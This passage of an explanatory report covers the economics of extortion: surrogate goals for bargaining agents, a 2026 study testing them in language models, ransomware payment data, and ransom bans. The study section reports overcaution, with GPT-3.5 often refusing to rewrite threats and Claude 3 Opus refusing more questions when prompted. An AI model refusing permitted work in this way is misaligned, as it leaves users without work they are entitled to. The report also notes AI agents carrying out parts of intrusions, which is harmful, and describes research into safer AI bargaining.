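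| What the agent does | If Alice threatens to press the button | If Alice threatens to burn $500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays $1,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| Refuses, and Alice follows through | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice −$500, Bob $0 |

If the agent pays 70 percent of the time and Alice always carries out the threat after a refusal, she makes $550 on average with either threat. Bob loses an average of $3,700 with the first threat and $700 with the second.

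This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. It is "safe" because Bob doesn't have to guess whether Alice would have followed through or whether his agent would have paid. Alice has a reason to resist or ignore a never-pay policy because it takes money away from her, whereas a surrogate goal takes nothing from her.

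The surrogate goal doesn't save Bob the ransom, and it works only if Alice believes his agent has it. If she suspects that the agent doesn't mind her burning money, she will go back to threatening to press the button. Even if she believes the agent does mind, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by having the agent give in slightly less often to threats against his savings, but that would change how the agent responds to an attacker who has never heard of surrogate goals.

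The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends choosing a surrogate goal unrelated to the original goal. If the agent's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat against Bob would target both goals at once. A threatener might also threaten both goals together to make the threat as large as possible. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* explains that each side would be better off under any safe Pareto improvement than under none, but the two sides may prefer different ones.

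Surrogate goals are harder to use when threats are cheap to carry out. The harmless act has to cost Alice as much as the harmful one, so if pressing the button costs her $1, Bob's agent has to pay $1,000 to stop her from burning a dollar. Because anyone can burn a dollar, the agent would also have to check that the person making the threat could really have destroyed Bob's savings. If the attacker can sell stolen data after a refusal, burning money is a worse deal for them than the real threat. Ordinary ransomware locks the files before any bargaining starts, so a surrogate would help only if the attacker made the threat before locking them.

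### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumors about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

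The model has to say whether the victim should give in. The researchers asked 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it would. If a model gives in to the rumor threat 40 percent of the time, it should also give in to the money-burning threat 40 percent of the time. They tried four methods:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones.
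3. A program takes the model through three separate steps. The model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.
4. The program runs the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Because the steps are separate, the model making the decision never sees any mention of surrogate goals. If it were told that the threat was harmless, it might be less likely to pay, which would defeat the purpose. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.

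The researchers measured the average squared difference between the two rates of giving in, so a score of 0.001 means a gap of roughly 3 percentage points.

| Test | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Separate steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats surrogate threats like ordinary ones | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| Treats ordinary threats as before | Poor | No detectable change | No detectable change |
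| Ignores pointless threats | Varies by model | Generally good | Good |
| Change in behavior when money might burn without any threat | A little over 5 points, or more than 10 if the model answers without reasoning first | About 9 points | 1 to 5 points |
| Effect on general ability tests | Sometimes a large drop | Little or none | Little or none |

The fourth row comes from 1,216 extra scenarios that test whether the surrogate goal affects other decisions. For example, an agent with a poorly implemented goal might spend its owner's money campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at the ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 didn't get worse. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the separate steps because they caused the fewest side effects. With GPT-3.5, though, that method gave usable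 results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

None of these results measures how often an AI agent would pay an extortionist. Some models at first refused every threat, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones. These instructions partly determined the rates of giving in that the researchers then matched.

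The experiments also used old models (GPT-3.5, a GPT-4 preview version and Claude 3 Opus), and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Newer models follow complicated instructions far better, so a simple prompt might now work much better than it did here. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for checking whether models behave or reason in ways that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

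Nobody in the experiment played the threatener. The models read a written threat, answered it once, and could only give in or refuse. A real victim might run its own advertising to answer the rumors, but it isn't obvious what the matching response to a burned banknote would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest letting other agents try both kinds of threat and measuring how much they can extract with each. That would also test whether extortionists believe that Bob's agent dreads the burning of money. They have little way to check this from outside, and Bob gains by claiming it whether or not it is true.

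## Payment records from ransomware and mass extortion

In the experiments, one attacker faced one or two victims at a time. A criminal group called CL0P (also written Clop) has threatened hundreds or thousands of organizations at once, six times since late 2020. Each time, it copied data from many organizations that used the same business software, then demanded money from each not to publish it. It didn't lock anyone's files, so this was data-only extortion. CL0P barely changed its method, which makes it easier to see how victims' responses changed.

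### CL0P's mass campaigns

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates the payment rate, the share of extorted victims who pay, for most of these campaigns. Coveware negotiates with extortionists on victims' behalf and draws on its own cases. GuidePoint Security, which also handles negotiations, searched cryptocurrency records for payments and lists those it could confirm in *The Economics of Clop's Zero-Day Campaigns*. The fourth column below is Coveware's rate multiplied by the number of organizations.

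| Campaign | Organizations affected | Payment rate (Coveware) | Implied payers | Payments confirmed (GuidePoint) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accellion, 2020–21 | 100 or more | About 25% | 25 or more | No figure |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 | 3, totaling $5.3 million |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 | 6, totaling at least $34.3 million |
| Cleo, 2024–25 | Several hundred | No payments recorded | 0 | 9, totaling $12.4 million |
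| Oracle EBS, 2025 | 234 claimed by CL0P | Among the lowest | Unknown | 1, of $3 million |

MOVEit victims paid at an eighth of the rate of GoAnywhere victims a few months earlier, but more than twice as many paid because CL0P reached about twenty times as many organizations. Lawfare counts 2,773 organizations affected by MOVEit, so a 2.5 percent payment rate means about 69 payers. At the time, Coveware estimated that CL0P could earn $75 million to $100 million, which would be $1.1 million to $1.4 million per payer.

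Reaching more victims can therefore make up for a very low payment rate. The tool CL0P used in the Accellion campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If the MOVEit tool cost $300,000, that is $108 per victim. At $1.1 million per payment, CL0P would have recovered that cost if 1 victim in 10,000 had paid, and about 1 in 40 did. Sorting the data and negotiating would have cost extra.

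Wider reach also lowers the payment rate, even if no victim becomes less willing to pay. CL0P affected some MOVEit victims only indirectly, through other organizations that held their data, and these victims may have had less to lose. But wider reach can't explain why payment rates didn't recover in the later Cleo and Oracle EBS campaigns, which were each around a tenth the size of MOVEit.

For Cleo, Coveware saw nobody pay, while GuidePoint confirmed nine payments among more than 350 organizations that CL0P named. That is 2.6 percent, about the same as Coveware's rate for MOVEit. The two firms could both be right about what they saw, since Coveware counts only its own cases and GuidePoint only the payments it can trace. By GuidePoint's count, Cleo brought in more than twice as much as GoAnywhere, so CL0P's income didn't fall steadily from one campaign to the next.

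The single confirmed Oracle EBS payment works out to about $12,800 for each organization that CL0P claimed as a victim. GuidePoint calls this a poor return because someone had to sort and check terabytes of data from hundreds of organizations, negotiate with dozens of them, and host the files. Most of this is work that used to limit extortionists. If software did it for a few dollars per victim, $12,800 would be an excellent return.

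### Why a believable threat earned less

CL0P's victims had good reason to think it would publish their data. It was still adding Oracle EBS victims to its leak site in February 2026. GuidePoint points out that because most victims don't pay, CL0P has to publish to keep its threat credible, as the reputation models predict. Publishing takes resources, since each victim's data can run to several terabytes and CL0P has to host a full copy before other people's computers can help distribute it.

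Other groups have also carried out their threats. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) describes two cases. Stadler Rail, a Swiss train manufacturer, refused to pay $12.3 million in July 2026, and the group Everest published 201 gigabytes of its data. The state of Berlin refused to pay $2.3 million, and the group Rhysida published 5.7 terabytes, including citizens' personal information.

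So p was high. Coveware's comparison of the campaigns suggests that victims changed their minds about what they would get by paying. In MOVEit, many victims could work out what CL0P had taken, so they had less need to talk to it. In Cleo, the data wasn't very sensitive. In Oracle EBS, the data often was sensitive, and victims generally couldn't tell what had been taken. Coveware thinks those conditions would have produced high payment rates in 2021, but in 2025 few victims even replied.

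One reason is that much of the harm comes whether or not the victim pays. The victim still has to notify customers and regulators, and Coveware says paying doesn't meaningfully reduce the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose a theft will cost a company $100,000, of which $60,000 goes on notices, regulators and lawyers. Payment can protect only the other $40,000. If p is 0.95 and the company thinks there is an even chance that the attacker will keep its promise, then under the rule for a single threat, it should pay no more than $18,000. Counting the whole $100,000 as D would raise that limit to $45,000.

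Promises to delete stolen data also became less credible in February 2024, when police from several countries took over the LockBit group's systems and found data that victims had paid it to delete. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), many lawyers and incident responders had recommended paying because LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its word. But nobody outside the group could check whether it had deleted the data, so keeping it did LockBit no harm until the police found it.

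In 2026, MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data, but the group later listed MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. The same year, a new group called Icarus stole customers' sales records from Klue, which sells market intelligence software. Someone reportedly paid for deletion, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of the data. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), other criminals had apparently broken into Icarus itself, though the details remain unclear.

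### The Silent Ransom Group leak

The Silent Ransom Group steals confidential files, especially from law firms, and demands payment to keep them private. In the second quarter of 2026, a few large payments, many of them to this group, raised the average ransom paid by Coveware's clients 176 percent to $1.88 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000.

Someone then leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chat logs. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the leak revealed the identities of several victims who had paid to keep their incidents private.

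LockBit broke its promise, but even a group that intends to keep stolen data secret can lose control of it. The promise credibility s therefore depends on the attacker's security as well as its honesty, and a victim can judge neither from outside. A payment that looks successful after six months can also fail after two years, so any figure for s based on recently closed cases is probably too high.

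The leak is too recent to have caused the long fall in payment rates. It may make future victims more reluctant to pay, but there was no sign of that by the end of September, when Coveware's rates had risen slightly.

Some victims still pay to keep stolen data private when it matters enough. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports GuidePoint's estimate that ShinyHunters, another group that steals data without encrypting it, has received about $600,000 per payment traced to it in 2026. By late September, CL0P had named about 71 victims of its sixth campaign, which targeted users of the engineering software Windchill, and GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. GuidePoint attributes this to CL0P having taken mostly engineering files, which create less regulatory pressure than customers' personal data.

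Encryption still earns attackers more than data-only extortion, because a victim can test a key as soon as it arrives. GuidePoint estimates that Akira, which encrypts victims' systems, took more than $73 million in 2025, against about $15 million for CL0P's Cleo and Oracle EBS campaigns combined. Coveware expects some groups to return to encryption for this reason. It says data-only extortion survives because the campaigns are "cheap to execute and scalable", so attackers can tolerate most victims refusing to pay.

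### Recent payment rates and totals

Four firms publish the most cited figures. Coveware and GuidePoint report on their own clients. Chainalysis traces payments in cryptocurrency records (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms.

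| Source | Period | Payment rate | Amount paid | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coveware | July–September 2026 | A little over 20% | Median $400,000, average $1.03 million | Own cases only |
| GuidePoint | July–September 2026 | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 | 2,760 victims on leak sites, up 75% in a year |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | 28% | Median about $59,600, total $820 million | Claimed attacks up 50% in a year |
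| Verizon | October 2024–November 2025 | 31% | Median $139,875 | Ransomware in 48% of breaches |

GuidePoint's rate comes from only 29 cases, so about six clients paid. A year earlier, half of its 18 clients paid. Its clients tend to have suffered severe attacks, which makes them more likely to consider paying.

Coveware's longer series is steadier. Its payment rate was 28 percent in early 2024, rose to 36 percent that spring, and then mostly declined to a record low of 19 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 15 percent of victims of data-only extortion paid, which is still several times the 2 percent payment rate at which the human-run attack in the earlier example breaks even.

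Chainalysis's payment rate fell much faster. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts it at 78.9 percent in 2022, 72.2 percent in 2023, 63.8 percent in 2024 and below 30 percent in 2025. Victims probably didn't change their behavior that much in one year, since Coveware's clients didn't. The rate seems to rely on the number of attacks that gangs claim, and Chainalysis warns about those claims. The response firm Arete told it that several groups had been reposting old victims, or victims from other groups' sites. False claims add no payments, so more of them would lower the rate.

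Claims of attacks are hard to check. Coker reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, and that victims had confirmed 247 of them. Many real victims keep quiet, so the other 2,380 claims aren't necessarily false.

It isn't clear whether the number of payers is rising or falling. Leak sites listed about 1,580 victims in the third quarter of 2025 and 2,760 a year later. These counts can stand in for the number of people threatened if both grew in the same proportion, which is a very rough assumption. At Coveware's payment rates (23 percent, then about 21 percent), payers would have risen from about 360 to 580. At GuidePoint's rates (50 percent, then 21 percent), they would have fallen from about 790 to 580.

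Chainalysis counted $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8 percent less than the $892 million it now counts for 2024. It expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments, so the total was probably about flat. Claimed attacks rose 50 percent, so income per claimed attack fell by roughly a third or more.

The security firm Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a victim's network, which criminals buy from one another, has also fallen, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, a drop of 69 percent. It attributed the drop to automation, competition and an oversupply of low-quality access. Access is only one part of the attack cost k, but if the rest fell as quickly, attackers could earn less from each victim and still make more profit.

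GuidePoint draws a similar conclusion for insurers and others who estimate the chance of an attack, saying that risk models "that assume attacker effort is a limiting factor should be revisited." It says that AI agents now carry out parts of intrusions and expects more losses at organizations that used to be too small to justify a person's time.

Almost all of these figures come from firms that sell incident response, security products or analysis. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, and companies have more reason to buy backups once they have learned not to rely on paying. Chainalysis sells the tracing tools it uses to produce its totals. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and a falling payment rate could hurt Coveware's ransom negotiation business. But the firms choose what to count, and outsiders can't inspect the cases.

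The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network counts the ransomware payments that financial institutions report, which provides a partial check. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), the total fell by a third in 2024 to $734 million, while the number of incidents fell only 2 percent. The official figures thus also show attackers earning less from a similar number of attacks, at least for that year. About 60 percent of payments were $250,000 or less.

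### Surveys in which most victims paid

Surveys produce very different results. Proofpoint (2026), which sells email security, commissioned a survey of 953 security professionals in 12 countries. According to IT Brew, 54 percent of the affected organizations, and 93 percent of those in the United States, had paid a ransom in the past year.

The main difference is who is in the sample. Coveware sees victims who hired a negotiator, and Veeam says Coveware advises them to start from not paying. Its data leave out companies that quietly pay a small ransom, which makes payment look rarer, and companies that throw the note away, which makes it look more common. Proofpoint's respondents are security staff who agreed to answer questions about ransomware, and they may remember an attack that ended in a payment better than one that came to nothing.

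The surveys also count organizations, while negotiators count incidents. A company that suffers three attacks in a year and pays after one of them counts as a payer in the survey, but as two refusals and one payment in a count of incidents. If every company suffered three attacks and had an independent 23 percent chance of paying each time, 54 percent would pay at least once. Real companies don't all suffer three attacks a year, so this difference in counting can explain only part of the gap.

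The type of attack also affects how often victims pay. IT Brew says the payments were made to regain access to data, which suggests the attackers had locked files. Coveware's cases now include many in which the attacker only stole data, and those victims pay less often.

The 93 percent payment rate for American victims is hard to reconcile with the other records. GuidePoint found that 42 percent of the 2,760 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026 were American, or about 1,160. If they were the 7 percent who refused to pay, about 15,400 other American victims would have paid in those three months. At Chainalysis's median payment of about $59,600, those payments would total more than $900 million, more than Chainalysis traced worldwide in all of 2025. Either most of the leak-site claims are false or 93 percent is far too high for American victims in general.

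The security company Sophos polled 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organizations had suffered an attack. Its *State of Ransomware* (2026) reports that the median payment fell 62 percent in two years. Verizon's median also fell, from $150,000 to $139,875, but GuidePoint's average and Chainalysis's median both rose. The typical payment is hard to estimate because a few large payments can move the average and each firm sees a different mix of victims.

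### What happened after victims paid

Estimates of the re-extortion rate vary widely. About 8 percent of the paying victims in Meurs and colleagues' police and incident-response files are known to have been extorted again, compared with 37 percent of payers in Proofpoint's survey. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) gives 22 percent for Britain. The files may omit demands made after a case closed, and the survey may include demands that were part of the original negotiation.

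An earlier issue of *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* reports a Veeam survey in which 69 percent of payers had suffered more than one attack. This is weaker evidence of re-extortion, because the later attacks could have come from unrelated criminals who didn't know about the payment, and organizations with poor security would be attacked repeatedly whether or not they paid.

Even Proofpoint's 37 percent is less than the 58 percentage points needed to justify refusing the $50,000 demand in the earlier example. But the same evidence lowers s, which can make refusing the better choice.

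The records also conflict on whether paying gets locked files back. Few payers in Meurs and colleagues' records had trouble getting a working key, but in Proofpoint's survey only 56 percent of those who paid one ransom regained access to their data. A working key doesn't guarantee full recovery. In Veeam's survey, only 10 percent of payers got back more than 90 percent of their data, and most recovered less than half.

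### Older threats that were mostly bluffs

Extortionists sent threats to huge numbers of people long before AI agents existed. Many of these threats were empty, because emailing a threat took much less effort than carrying it out.

In sextortion spam, which became common in 2018, the sender claims to have recorded the recipient watching pornography and threatens to send the video to friends and family. Senders often quoted one of the recipient's old passwords, taken from some unrelated leak, to make the story believable. In nearly all of these mass mailings there was no video, so nobody could carry out the threat. (Sextortion by someone who really has the pictures is a different and far more dangerous crime.)

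Cisco's security research team, Talos, examined about 233,000 sextortion emails in 2018. The emails listed 58,611 Bitcoin addresses, 83 of which had received money, about $146,000 in total. If each of the 83 had one payer, 1 email in 2,800 brought in a payment. The total comes to about 63 cents per email, far more than an email costs to send. *Spams Meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston et al., 2019) used 4.3 million emails to estimate that sextortion spammers had made at least $1.3 million in 11 months.

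In December 2018, emails to offices and schools across the United States and Canada threatened to set off bombs unless the recipients paid $20,000. Police found no bombs, and hardly anyone seems to have paid. People still evacuated buildings, so an empty threat can do harm even when almost nobody pays.

Threats of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working, were also often empty. In 2016 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported that more than 100 of its existing and prospective customers had received demands for 10 to 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000, from a group calling itself the Armada Collective. Cloudflare found no case in which the group had attacked anyone. The group had given several victims the same payment address, so it couldn't have known who had paid. Victims had still sent it more than $100,000.

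The senders couldn't tell which recipients had paid, so paying made no difference to anyone's risk and no payment was worthwhile. Recipients could have worked this out by comparing their emails, but each saw only one.

Later groups mixed bluffs with real attacks. In 2020 the FBI warned of a wave of demands that often came with a short demonstration attack. Most organizations that let the deadline pass reported no further attack or blocked the one that came, but several suffered disruption. A few real attacks can make many empty threats more believable, as long as victims can't tell which threats are empty.

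### DeadBolt's automatic keys

DeadBolt, ransomware that appeared in January 2022, automated both its threats and the delivery of keys to victims who paid. It locked the files on internet-connected storage devices that households and small businesses use for backups and shared files, then demanded 0.03 bitcoin, initially worth about $1,100, with no negotiation. Victims who paid received the key in a small transaction on Bitcoin's public ledger.

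The promise to supply keys after payment was unusually credible because anyone could see on the ledger that earlier payers had received them. A law firm that pays an extortionist to stay silent cannot get similar evidence.

Chainalysis estimated that DeadBolt collected more than $2.3 million from 4,923 victims in 2022, an average of $476. Its operators could profit from payments that small because no one had to spend time on each victim. This is the low fixed price that Meurs and colleagues predicted for automated attacks.

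The security company Trend Micro put the payment rate at about 8 percent in mid-2022. Dutch police later said that DeadBolt had locked more than 20,000 devices worldwide. Dividing Chainalysis's count of payers by that number would give a rate closer to a quarter, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same period or devices.

Because the ransomware operators' system released keys automatically, Dutch police were also able to get keys without paying. In October 2022 they sent ransom payments, received 155 keys, and canceled the payments before the Bitcoin network had confirmed them. The operators soon noticed and made their system wait for confirmation before releasing a key.

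## Evidence from ransom bans and no-concession policies

Ransomware victims have been paying less often even where no law bans payment. Bans on ransomware payments are recent and cover few victims, so there is little evidence on whether a ban would reduce payments further. Governments have tried to stop kidnapping ransoms for about half a century, and researchers have studied the results.

### Italy's frozen assets

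In March 1991 Italy passed a law to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims and their close families so that they couldn't raise a ransom. Ransom kidnapping had almost disappeared by the late 1990s, but most of the fall came before the law, according to counts compiled in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia.

| Period | Ransom kidnappings in Italy | Average per year |
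| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–84 | 511 | 46 |
| 1985–94 | 102 | 10 |

Even if all 102 kidnappings of the second period had happened before 1991, the average for those six years would have been 17 a year, less than half the earlier rate, so the law can explain only the last part of the decline. Other writers usually credit the law together with the cocaine trade, which offered the mafia more money for less risk. Barbieri and Mete treat both as contributing factors but give more weight to police behavior and to politics, since parties had begun to compete over protecting victims' lives.

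The law may have done more to shorten kidnappings. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. Kidnappers held their victims for just under two months on average. Before 1991, judges and police could choose to freeze a family's assets. The law made freezing mandatory and restricted kidnap insurance, and captivity was significantly shorter afterward.

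Detotto and colleagues use a model to explain how this could happen. In it, the family's offer grows as it sells property and borrows. If another week would bring the kidnapper $10,000 more but cost $6,000 in guarding, food and the risk of arrest, the kidnapper waits. If a freeze cuts the weekly growth to $2,000, waiting is no longer worthwhile. The data also fit the model in that kidnappers held people longer when the family's wealth was hard to sell. But the 134 cases exclude the 28 victims who died, so the data cannot show whether the law made deaths more likely.

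The same three economists, Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, are more positive about deterrence in their encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping*. They say that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but may affect how long captivity lasts and how many hostages die.

Colombia outlawed ransom payments in 1993, but its Constitutional Court struck down central parts of the law later that year. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jenkins (2018) says that the Italian and Colombian bans had little apparent effect. In some years kidnappers in Colombia took more than 2,000 people. Because the Colombian ban lasted only months, it is weak evidence of what a lasting ban would do.

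### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

A government can also refuse to pay without stopping families from doing so. The United States and Britain say they make no concessions to terrorists who hold their citizens. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested whether this policy protects their citizens, using political kidnappings worldwide from 1978 to 2013. They compared the two countries with the rest of the European Union and with ten "concessionaires", mostly European countries whose governments reportedly pay. The table gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers won a concession, as Jenkins reports it.

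| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The governments' policies differ less than their statements suggest. Kidnappers still won concessions in about one in nine American cases, sometimes because another government gave in on America's behalf.

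Brandt and colleagues estimated how the average rate of kidnappings changed after kidnappers had won concessions. Their Bayesian Poisson changepoint model treats the number of kidnappings as random around that average, which can also shift at dates estimated from the data, for instance when a new terrorist group appears. They found that concessions led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978.

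Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, quotes Sandler's simpler version, that giving in is "trading one for one" because each hostage freed leads to about one more kidnapping. That would produce a smaller effect. If kidnappers take 100 citizens of a conceding country and win concessions in 24 cases, those lead to 24 more kidnappings, which lead to about 6 more, and so on, for a total of about 131. At the American concession rate the total is 112, so the conceding country has 17 percent more kidnappings.

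An earlier estimate, from Brandt and Sandler's *Hostage taking* (2009), fits better. They found that past concessions had a stronger effect on later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did. Detotto and colleagues cite the 2009 estimate as two to three extra kidnappings per concession. At two and a half, the totals would be about 247 and 137, the first about 80 percent higher than the second.

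None of this proves that the concessions caused the kidnappings. A group that grows stronger can take more hostages and also bargain harder for each one, so kidnappings and concessions would rise together. Jenkins raises the related problem that after 2001 Al Qaeda's kidnappers took many of their hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

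### Why Jenkins doubts that the policy deters

Jenkins has studied hostage cases since the early 1970s and has worked on private ransom negotiations. Using a terrorism database, he counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016.

| Years | Americans kidnapped |
| --- | --- |
| 1970–79 | 78 |
| 1980–89 | 66 |
| 1990–99 (no data for 1993) | 118 |
| 2000–09 | 48 |
| 2010–16 | 46 |

The United States adopted its policy in 1973, and the table shows no clear drop afterward. The average is about eight kidnappings a year, and a count that small varies by about three through chance alone, so a policy that prevented a quarter of them would be hard to detect.

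Comparing hostage numbers by nationality doesn't settle the matter either. Using a different count, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* lists 225 American hostages since 2001, against 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons, and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. But nobody knows how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. Sandler expects Americans to be the main target whatever their government does, and argues that even more would be taken hostage if it paid.

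Jenkins suggests that kidnappers might ignore the policy because they don't know about it, don't believe it, or want something else, such as publicity. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings and probably didn't know what Washington's policy was. Unknown people, in most cases probably criminals after cash, carried out another 118. They would have been happy to take a ransom from a family or an employer, and the US government doesn't stop private parties from paying.

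He finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. In Brazil, urban guerrillas exchanged the American ambassador for 15 prisoners in September 1969, the German ambassador for 40 in June 1970, and the Swiss ambassador, kidnapped that December, for 70. In Argentina, the government refused concessions, so guerrillas turned to corporations, and corporate ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A ban that covers only some victims could similarly shift extortion to the others.

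Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers matters most. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, often with help from the FBI, yet these kidnappings are uncommon because kidnappers can expect a long prison sentence. In Brazil, which had made concessions, and Uruguay, which had not, kidnappings declined after the state crushed the groups responsible, often brutally.

### What refusing costs the hostages

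These policies seem to affect what happens to hostages, whatever they do to the number taken. New America found that 81 percent of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. Jenkins cites a West Point study that found jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages, 32 percent of their British ones, and 12 percent of other Westerners.

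Even if Brandt and colleagues are right about deterrence, refusing to concede may not save lives. Suppose that kidnappers take 100 citizens of a conceding country and kill 12 of them. If conceding increases kidnappings by 87 percent, the highest estimate, they would have taken only about 53 people had the country refused. Of these, 17 would die at the British death rate and 25 at the American rate. Refusing saves lives in this example only if kidnappers kill fewer than about 22 percent of the hostages whose governments refuse.

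The policy doesn't explain the whole difference in death rates, since jihadist groups had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons. The calculation also leaves out people killed with weapons bought with ransom money, and preventing those deaths is now one of the main arguments for the American policy. Still, a government that looked only at the number of kidnappings would overlook much of the policy's harm.

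### Insurers who allow payment

Where payment is legal, insurers have an interest in keeping ransoms low. In *Kidnap* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how a small group of insurers in the London market hires specialist negotiators, who bargain slowly and avoid generous offers because one high ransom raises what kidnappers expect for the next hostage. So insurers bear part of the cost that one payment imposes on other victims.

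Jenkins worked during the 1990s at Kroll, an investigations firm that responded to kidnappings for customers of the insurer AIG. The team took on a new kidnapping about every two weeks and at one point was handling nine negotiations at once.

Insurance can also make kidnapping more attractive to kidnappers. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes*, a theoretical study, concludes that insurance benefits a risk-averse family as long as it doesn't raise the chance of a kidnapping too much. Specialist negotiators hold ransoms down, but this depends on negotiations being few and slow enough for them to manage. An attacker who sent a million small demands with a one-day deadline would leave them no time to negotiate.

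### Bans on public bodies in North Carolina and Florida

North Carolina banned its state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware attackers in 2021, and Florida passed a similar ban in 2022. North Carolina also forbids public bodies from communicating with the attacker. This rule resembles Schelling's suggestion that a victim become impossible to reach, since officials can't be talked into paying if they aren't allowed to reply.

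Both bans apply to victims whom attackers can easily identify, which should make deterrence easier, but their effect on attacks is hard to measure. Suppose attackers hit 20 public bodies in a state in a typical year. The count would often vary between 11 and 29 by chance alone, so a ban would have to prevent nearly half of the attacks for its effect to stand out in a single year. Attackers' tools, police operations and reporting rules also change from year to year. Counting payments would show whether officials obey the law, but attackers could fail to notice the ban even if every official obeyed it.

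### Britain's plan

On December 3, 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The Cabinet Office calls this the first ban of its kind in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Britain already forbids government departments to pay ransoms and forbids anyone to pay people under sanctions.

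The ban will also cover data-only extortion, and organizations that break it will face penalties including fines, according to BBC reporting cited by Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. Private companies outside the ban can still pay, but medium and large ones will have new duties. CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* gives the deadlines:

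- A company must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it.
- It must send a second report after 28 days.
- Organizations outside the ban that pay a ransom must tell the government within 24 hours of paying.

The last of these replaces a stronger proposal. In 2025 the government said it would develop a system in which victims outside the ban told officials before they paid. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the authorities would then have reviewed the planned payment and tried to block money going to known criminal groups. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of this in the new announcement. The review would have worked somewhat like the outside trustee in the earlier discussion of never-pay policies. A notice sent after payment can help the police but can't stop the payment.

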